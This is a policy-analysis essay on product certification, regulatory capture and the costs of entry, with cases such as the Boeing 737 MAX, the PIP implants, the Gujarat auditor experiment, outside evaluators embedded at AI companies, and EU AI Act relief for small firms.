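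Certification could achieve some of the same goals without an exemption. If the law set the same testing period for every developer, companies would not have to negotiate a delay. But a regulator needs time to write such a rule, whereas researchers at two companies could share information about a new jailbreak the day they find it. The case for exempting the sharing of security information is therefore stronger than that for exempting agreed slowdowns.

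## Oversight when firms and certifiers are few

An industry of few firms is easier to oversee in two respects, contrary to part of the critics' fourth premise. A regulator can assign more inspectors to each firm, and large firms can afford safety departments, which give inspectors records to read and staff to question.

A regulator with few firms to watch has little to compare them with. If one of twenty robot makers claims that a second braking sensor is unaffordable, the regulator can look at what the other nineteen do. If there are only two makers, it may have to take the claim on trust. Inspectors with specialist skills may also expect their next job to be at one of the companies they inspect. And a threat to shut down one of two suppliers is less credible than a threat to shut down one of twenty, because customers would have only one other supplier.

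### How to recognise capture

The classic economic account of regulatory capture is Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out entrants. Suppose a rule costs each of a million buyers €10 a year and brings each of five firms €2 million. The firms have good reason to lobby for it, but hardly any buyer has reason to fight it. Five firms can also organise more easily than fifty, so concentration should make capture more likely.

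Stigler's best evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits were stricter where railways carried goods over short distances and so competed more directly with trucks, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker.

Later economists doubted that industries get their way so completely. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) modelled politicians who weigh producers' support against consumers' votes, so neither group gets everything it wants. Soon afterwards, Congress deregulated airlines and trucking over the objections of many protected firms. Carpenter (2004) showed in *Protection without Capture* that even an honest regulator can look captured, because if it is cautious about applicants it does not know, established companies get faster approval without lobbying.

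Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately to cause the shift.

Job moves between regulators and industry do not meet this standard by themselves. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents were lower in quality. But deHaan and colleagues (2015), who followed 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator, found that the prospect of a private-sector job generally went with tougher enforcement, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show their skills.

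### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. About 1,500 people on Boeing's payroll checked compliance on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them. By November 2016 these employees were responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The practical justification is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire 1,500 equally qualified people.

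In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and that key FAA staff did not know this. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

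Some of this was deception rather than capture. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and an agency cannot be blamed for favouring a company when it does not know about the danger. Other findings come closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in October 2018, weeks before the first crash.

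Competition also contributed to the failure. Boeing launched the MAX in a hurry because airlines were ordering Airbus's updated A320. It also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS. A monopolist would have faced less of this pressure.

#### Did Boeing's importance protect it?

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, the EU within two, and the FAA on the third day.

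A shortage of alternative aircraft cannot explain why the FAA grounded the 737 MAX later than Chinese and European regulators did, because Chinese and European airlines needed their aircraft too. The FAA's closeness to Boeing is a more likely explanation, though the agency said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes. The FAA was strict once it acted, and kept the MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months, which cost Boeing far more than any fine.

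The criminal case is better evidence that size brings protection. In 2021 Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of Boeing's 2018 revenue. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The government then settled again, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that dismissal served the public interest. A conviction could have endangered Boeing's contracts with the US military, which has few other suppliers. But prosecutors often settle with smaller companies too, so the outcome does not prove that Boeing received special treatment.

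In 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and managers may not interfere with those employees' work. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems. After a panel blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited how many MAX jets the company could build each month.

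Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's work, but the European agency EASA carried out its own review before letting the MAX fly again. Duplicate certification is expensive for entrants, but it provides a second opinion when one regulator is too close to a company.

### When the maker pays the certifier

A private certifier has a more direct conflict of interest than the FAA, because its income comes from the firms it checks. Suppose it cares only about money and has found a serious fault in a client's product. Refusing a certificate raises the chance that the client will leave by r, and the client's future business is worth V. If the certifier approves the product, there is a probability p that the fault will come to light, which would cost the certifier L in damages and lost reputation. It will approve the product if

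rV > pL

Suppose a client has a 60 percent chance of leaving if the certifier refuses approval (r), and its business is worth €500,000 (V). Refusing then has an expected cost of €300,000. If a wrongful approval has a 1 percent chance of being discovered (p), and discovery would cost the certifier €20 million (L), approving has an expected cost of €200,000, so the certifier approves. It would refuse if the client could not leave, or if the chance of discovery doubled, which would raise the expected cost of approving to €400,000.

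The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to about 300,000 women around the world. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder went to prison, and French appeal courts held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

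TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and the case does not show that TÜV knowingly protected its client. But a certifier that depends on its clients' fees has little reason to search for fraud if the rules do not require it. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence that something was wrong. The Medical Device Regulation now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. It also bars makers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one, though makers still choose and pay the notified body.

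Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test, so even an honest laboratory would have passed them. European car makers could choose which national authority approved their cars, and they paid the laboratories that did the testing. But Volkswagen also used the software to deceive the US Environmental Protection Agency, which did not compete with other certifiers for its business.

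Conflicts of interest may better explain why European authorities did not look for the cheating. The European Commission's own scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University eventually exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The EU's reform lets the Commission test cars already on sale and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. This raises the chance of discovery in the formula but does not change who pays.

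### Auditors in Gujarat and garages in New York

Neither scandal shows how often private certifiers are too lenient, because nobody writes about the honest ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In the control group, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, four things changed:

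- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without warning the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate improvement.

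Random assignment reduces r to almost zero, and repeat measurements raise p. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a new machine is safe.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied competition among certifiers, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers there must have their cars tested, usually at a private garage, and the state limits the price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages also seemed to use leniency to attract business.

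The researchers did not assign competitors at random, so part of the difference could reflect the kinds of neighbourhood where garages cluster. But if competition raises r, we would expect garages to lose customers after a failed test, as they did. The price limit probably makes this worse, because garages that cannot compete on price have to compete on something else.

The result also appears outside garages. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default.

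### Too few certifiers

Reducing the number of certifiers weakens the incentive to be lenient but can create queues. In a simple queueing model, where applications arrive at random and certifiers share the work, the average time from application to decision is

1 / (capacity − applications)

with both numbers per year and the answer in years. If certifiers can handle 100 applications a year and receive 94, the average is two months. If one certifier with 5 percent of the capacity closes, the average rises to a year. A small shortage can therefore cause long delays like those at the EU's notified bodies.

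A certifier can also become too important to punish. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, leaving four large firms to audit most of the world's big companies. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. Its collapse would have left three firms, but it avoided prosecution by paying $456 million. In the formula, L falls when everyone knows the authorities need to keep a certifier in business.

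A public monopoly such as the FDA cannot lose clients to a competitor, but it also has no rivals to expose its mistakes or offer faster service. The Gujarat design is a compromise in which several auditors share the work and can replace one another, but do not compete to please the firms they check.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer from the inside. The best known is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six companies that signed the White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two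 leading developers, therefore share METR and have five other evaluators between them.

The agreements give evaluators very different access:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, no published end date | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to agreed topics, with some employees approved in advance | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
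| Publication | Anthropic cannot block a report but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Same right to request redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the METR team's company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data and details of model architecture among the things Anthropic may redact. The terms for the other two evaluators come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

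These arrangements partly avoid the usual conflict over fees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing power and equipment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its latest work at Anthropic, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. But evaluators still depend on the developer for access. If an evaluator might lose its next invitation by writing a harsh report, V in the formula is the value of that invitation. Working without fees also limits how many people an evaluator can employ.

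Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there by agreement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and close social ties to AI companies, which METR discloses. Legal authority does not guarantee effective oversight either. Dozens of government examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and did not stop trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion.

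METR's conduct so far gives some evidence that it is independent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have omitted the second point.

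#### What outsiders may read

The redactions are a more serious limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it announced in October. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

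A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Rivalry between a few leading firms thus gives each a reason to hide the evidence that outsiders need to check an evaluator's work. A regulator with a legal right to the documents and a duty to keep them secret could read them without passing them to competitors.

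OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilots fall far short of this. One points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. These limits matter because some of the most important evidence in the 737 MAX investigation concerned what individual employees knew.

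Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, but it also lets the company delay bad news.

Developers can also hire evaluators' staff or buy the evaluators themselves. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols mention conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could discourage such moves if the periods are long enough.

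### From invited evaluators to compulsory audits

The White House accord will bring in more auditors but does not settle what they must do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, a month after the deadline for appointing the auditors.

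If companies can choose any auditor, general audit firms will probably enter the market quickly. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the audit industry, warns that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Desai (2026), whose company sells accredited AI audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. The New York garages suggest the concern is justified. But established auditors would also gain from a rule that kept cheaper rivals out, so Stigler's argument applies to them as much as to AI companies.

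*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) offers a reason to care about independent audits in a concentrated market. In its model, an AI supplier is transparent enough to win customers and no more, because further transparency makes penalties more likely. Customers can monitor the system themselves, but they have less reason to when switching suppliers is expensive. In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60 percent without precautions. It falls to 37 percent when switching is very expensive and to 27 percent when switching is cheaper. Adding strong audit rights eliminates the risk, and with these numbers would do so even if switching remained expensive. The figures are illustrative, and the model assumes an auditor that the supplier cannot influence.

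When Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, a shortage of auditors would do less damage than it did under the EU's medical device rules, because a late audit delays a report without holding up a product. But if a later law let auditors block a release, each delay would cost the developer sales, and lawmakers would come under pressure to approve more auditors, including lenient ones.

The Gujarat experiment suggests how to expand the market safely. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign the auditors, and a government institute could repeat a sample of the tests. Purely random assignment would be difficult while evaluators are few and specialised. SecureBio and Goodfire, for example, could not easily do each other's work. The public body could still choose among qualified evaluators and rotate them every few years, so that no developer picks its own auditor.

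## Exemptions, tiers and sandboxes that lower the cost of entry

A government that wants certification but worries about keeping out new firms can exempt small firms, charge them less, let them sell on a trial basis, or accept a check already done by another company or country. These designs cut different costs, and some leave dangerous products unchecked for longer.

### Why firms stop growing at a threshold

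An exemption for small firms removes the whole cost of certification until they outgrow it. The prospect of losing the exemption can discourage them from growing. French labour law, for example, requires a firm with 50 workers to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties that a firm with 49 workers avoids. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far fewer French manufacturers with 50 workers than with 49.

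Firms bunch below the threshold because hiring a 50th worker triggers all the extra duties at once. A firm that would otherwise employ 52 people is better off staying at 49, while one with enough business for 200 accepts the duties. Firm sizes normally follow a smooth curve, so Garicano and colleagues could infer the cost of the duties from the excess of firms below 50, the gap just above it and the shortage of larger firms. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

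In the model, the law cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly through unemployment, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained because larger firms hired fewer people, which held wages down. Certifying a single kind of product would hardly affect a country's wages, so the GDP figures do not apply to it, but it would still give firms an incentive to stay small.

American banks reacted similarly to the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposed extra rules on banks with assets above $10 billion and more above $50 billion. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found clusters of banks just below both limits, but none there before the law and none at round numbers like $20 billion that triggered no rules. It estimated that the first set of rules cost a bank the equivalent of 0.41 percent of its annual profits and the second another 0.11 percent. For a bank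 with $50 billion in assets, that is about $4.2 million a year, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates are usually much higher, which is a reason to be cautious about manufacturers' estimates of certification costs too.

In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, the largest banks gained market share even though they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks limited their growth, and fewer small banks entered the market, although the extra rules did not apply to them. A new bank is probably worth less to investors if growth will bring higher costs, so an exemption may not protect entrants that hope to outgrow it.

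The $500 million revenue threshold in American AI laws should cause few developers to keep their revenue just below it, because the duties that apply above it cost far less than a developer would lose by limiting its sales.

### Do the smallest firms bear the heaviest burden?

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. Their share is about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. The estimates are based on ratings of how closely 19,636 job tasks relate to regulation and on pay data from about 1.2 million American workplaces. Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.3 to 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance is defined.

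Exemptions explain much of the rise in compliance costs as firms grow, because more rules apply to larger firms. Beyond 500 employees, firms can spread fixed costs more widely and hire specialists who handle compliance more efficiently. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that lenient enforcement explains small firms' lower costs.

This weakens the claim that regulation in general burdens the smallest firms most, but it is poor evidence about certification without exemptions. The study does not separately measure the one-off cost of setting up a compliance system and cannot include firms that never started. At the American averages, a robot start-up with a wage bill of €1.5 million would spend €20,000 to €50,000 a year on complying with every rule it faces. By the CEPS estimates for the AI Act, setting up a quality system alone would cost several times as much.

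The result also suggests that regulation could protect the largest firms even if start-ups are exempt. A company with 500 employees is more likely than a start-up to challenge a market leader soon, and it bears the heaviest regulatory burden. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) therefore recommends withdrawing relief more slowly as firms grow. This is easy with fees, which can rise with sales, but harder with tests, because a certifier must examine a robot's whole braking system whatever the size of the firm.

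### Size of the firm or risk of the product

A size exemption excuses small firms from certification, but liability deters these firms least because they cannot pay for the damage from a serious accident. The number of employees is also a poor measure of how much harm a firm could cause, because a firm of ten people can hire a contractor to build 10,000 robots.

Limits on units sold, like those in Europe's small-series approval for cars, correspond more closely to the danger. If each robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of seriously injuring someone, 50 robots will seriously injure one person every 20 years on average, and 10,000 robots will injure ten a year. But a limit on each firm does not limit the total. A hundred exempt firms selling 50 robots each could put 5,000 unchecked robots into warehouses, and the small size of each firm would not make the robots safer for the people working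 beside them.

Exempting low-risk products rather than small firms avoids this problem. The best evidence that lighter approval attracts new firms comes from the FDA's reclassification of medical devices, which was based on the product and not the size of its maker. Firm size is an even worse guide to risk for AI models, because a small developer's model can reach millions of people within days.

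### Lower fees and simpler documents

The EU's AI Act sets the same safety requirements for small and large firms but makes it cheaper for small ones to prove that they comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are firms that are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

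| Relief for makers of high-risk AI | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified technical form that notified bodies must accept | Yes | Yes |
| A quality system in proportion to the firm's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified versions of some parts of that system | Yes, if independent | No |
| Lower fees for outside checks | Yes | No |
| Priority access to the EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
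| A lower ceiling on fines | Yes | Yes |

The extension makes the step at 250 employees smaller, which should reduce bunching there. The independence condition could exclude some start-ups, because a firm normally fails it if a large company owns a quarter of its shares.

Nobody can yet measure whether the relief helps entrants, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 and August 2028. ACT, an association of small technology firms that Apple helps to fund, welcomes the changes in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), but notes that compliance for one high-risk product could still cost hundreds of thousands of euros and that there may be too few notified bodies.

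Most robot makers will not benefit directly from the AI Act's relief for small firms, because the 2026 law that spared them a second set of AI duties also took them outside most of the Act. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on documents and quality systems, so they could include the simplified documentation form for small firms. The Commission does not have to reflect the article on reduced fees.

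Lower fees may not help small firms much. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA charged $540,783 to review an application for premarket approval, or $135,196 if the firm's sales were below $100 million. The discount of about $406,000 is less than half a percent of the $94 million that Makower and colleagues estimated it costs to bring such a device to market. The FDA can make up the lost income from larger firms' fees, but a private notified body required to discount its fees for small firms may prefer larger clients. A public subsidy would therefore be a safer way to reduce the price.

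A shorter form barely reduces safety if the maker still has to run the same tests. A simplified quality system is riskier because it may remove procedures that would have caught a fault.

### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under a regulator's supervision before full approval, sometimes with temporary relief from particular rules. The firm learns early what evidence the regulator will want, so a sandbox reduces uncertainty more than the price of a certificate.

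The best evidence comes from the British financial regulator, the FCA, which opened its sandbox in 2016 and admitted firms in groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses the different entry dates to compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that were not. After entering, firms raised 15 percent more capital, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Entry probably helped because investors learned more about the firms and dealing with the regulator cost less.

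The FCA chose the participants, however, and comparing groups that entered at different times removes only part of the resulting selection bias. Investors may also have moved money into sandbox firms from similar firms outside, in which case the total number of entrants might not have grown. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 92 percent of the firms using its innovation services were first-time users, though these can include large companies. It also reports that 37 percent of applications involved AI.

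Robots are harder to trial than financial products because a serious injury can't be undone the way a bank can refund a customer. A trial therefore needs limits on how many robots are used and where, and a supervisor who can stop it. Britain's medicines regulator uses a sandbox to test AI medical tools before formal approval. *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that the second phase lasted 13 months. A trial that long could delay a start-up as much as certification does, unless the certifier accepts the results as evidence.

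Every EU country must have an AI sandbox by August 2027. *Article 58* of the AI Act makes access free for SMEs apart from exceptional costs. The 2026 amendments also let countries allow real-world tests outside a sandbox for AI in products such as machinery and vehicles, under a plan agreed with the authorities. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that governments have agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general. These principles may matter most to firms working in several countries, but *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) notes that the Commission's proposal was non-binding.

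A sandbox can also become a way around the rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let American AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill a mechanism for broad deregulation. Few AI products stay on the market for ten years, so a waiver of that length would exempt most of them for as long as they are sold.

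### Agreeing on software changes in advance

A sandbox helps a firm before its first approval, but software updates may require a robot maker to seek new approvals for years afterwards. For medical software, the FDA can approve planned changes in advance, so the maker doesn't need a new application for each one. This practice has had a basis in law since 2022. The maker's "predetermined change control plan" must describe the changes and their tests and assess the risks. A change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

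The small robot maker in the earlier example paid €43,500 a year to have three updates checked. If a plan costing €30,000 covered two of the three, the firm would save €29,000 a year, or €115,000 over five years, net of the plan's cost. An incumbent would save about as much on the same updates, but that would be a much smaller share of its sales. However, an experienced firm is better at predicting which changes it will need. No study has measured whether these plans attract entrants.

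Replacing repeated approval with a plan could improve or reduce safety. Faster updates fix known faults sooner, but if the agreed tests miss a new fault, no outsider reviews the update before it reaches customers. Monitoring and a quick way to restore the old version therefore matter more under a plan.

### Reusing another check

Small firms can also save money by reusing evidence about the parts they buy. A supplier of materials or components for medical devices can send confidential data to the FDA in a "master file" and let its customers cite the file in their own applications without seeing the data. A similar file could let an AI company support hundreds of robot makers' applications without showing them how it trained its model.

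The AI Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking this rule. But this requirement no longer covers robots, so a start-up building one would have to negotiate the same access with much less bargaining power than its supplier.

A check on a part is valid only for the conditions it covered. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996 because it reused navigation software that had worked reliably on Ariane 4, which flew a different path. A robot maker that reuses a model's test results must still show that its own robot stays within the conditions of those tests.

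Mutual recognition of certificates lowers the cost of entering foreign markets. If a certificate costs €700,000 in each of three markets, a firm that sells in all three saves €1.4 million. A start-up that sells only at home saves nothing and faces more foreign competitors. Recognition can therefore make a market less concentrated without helping local start-ups. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) found that such agreements generally increase trade, but that those covering only goods made in the participating countries increase trade within the group at the expense of imports from outside.

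When countries rely on another regulator's certification, that regulator's mistakes can spread to all of them, as happened with the 737 MAX. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States limit this risk for medical devices by sharing factory audits but deciding separately whether to approve each product. A manufacturer then pays for one audit instead of five.

### Private regulators that compete

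Hadfield and Clark (2023) go further in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their system would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum injury rate per million hours of robot operation.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it.
3. Every robot maker must choose one of them and pay for its services.
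4. The government audits the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Private regulators could win customers by finding cheaper or faster tests, and one might specialise in new entrants' unusual designs. No country has tried the full system for AI. The FAA adopted one element of it when it reformed Part 23, setting goals and letting makers choose how to meet them. The reform did not visibly transform the market for light aircraft.

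Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent private regulators from competing by being lenient, as New York's garages did. The government might succeed with common accidents, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon report more injuries. Leniency would be much harder to detect for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, where years without a disaster could reflect either good regulation or luck. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark hope to find in the private sector.

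### One robot maker under three rules

We can also use the small robot maker to compare the main designs. It spends €4 million on development and sells its robot for five years at €50,000 each. We assume that each robot costs €30,000 to build and that demand is equally likely to be 90 or 20 robots a year. The firm learns which at launch.

Full certification costs €0.7 million and takes a year. At the 30 percent return that start-up investors expect, tying up €4 million for that year costs another €1.2 million. The government chooses one of three rules:

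- *Flat rule.* Every robot needs full certification before sale.
- *Tiered rule.* A firm can self-certify for €50,000 and sell up to 50 robots a year. To sell more, it needs full certification.
- *Capped provisional approval.* After a three-month check costing €100,000, a firm can sell up to 100 robots in total, and must report every accident. To sell more, it needs full certification.

Under the two lighter rules, a firm with high demand applies for full certification at launch and receives it a year later.

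| | Flat | Tiered | Provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if demand is high | €3.1 million | €3.45 million | €3.9 million |
| Profit if demand is low | −€3.9 million | −€2.05 million | −€2.4 million |
| Average | −€0.4 million | €0.7 million | €0.75 million |
| Robots sold without full certification (high or low demand) | 0 | 50 or 100 | 90 or 100 |

The start-up would stay out of the market under the flat rule. Nearly all of its €0.7 million certification cost is for a quality system. An established company that already has one would pay about €15,000 for certification, and the wait would cost it €320,000 with financing at 8 percent. It would expect to earn about €1.17 million from the same robot. Most of the start-up's disadvantage comes from the wait. Halving the price of certification would still leave the start-up with a small expected loss, while halving the wait would give it an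 expected profit of €0.2 million.

The tiered rule lets the start-up enter the market but can discourage it from selling more than 50 robots a year. If demand were 51 to 58 robots a year, the firm would be better off selling 50 than paying for full certification. Provisional approval can also limit sales, since a firm that could sell 130 robots in total would stop at 100.

The two lighter rules are about equally profitable for the start-up, and either could leave up to 100 robots in use with a fault that full certification would have found. But under provisional approval, an outsider examines the design before the first sale, and accident reports may reveal the fault early. This advantage depends on the certifier being fast, because if the short check also took a year, the start-up would expect to lose €150,000 and would not enter the market.
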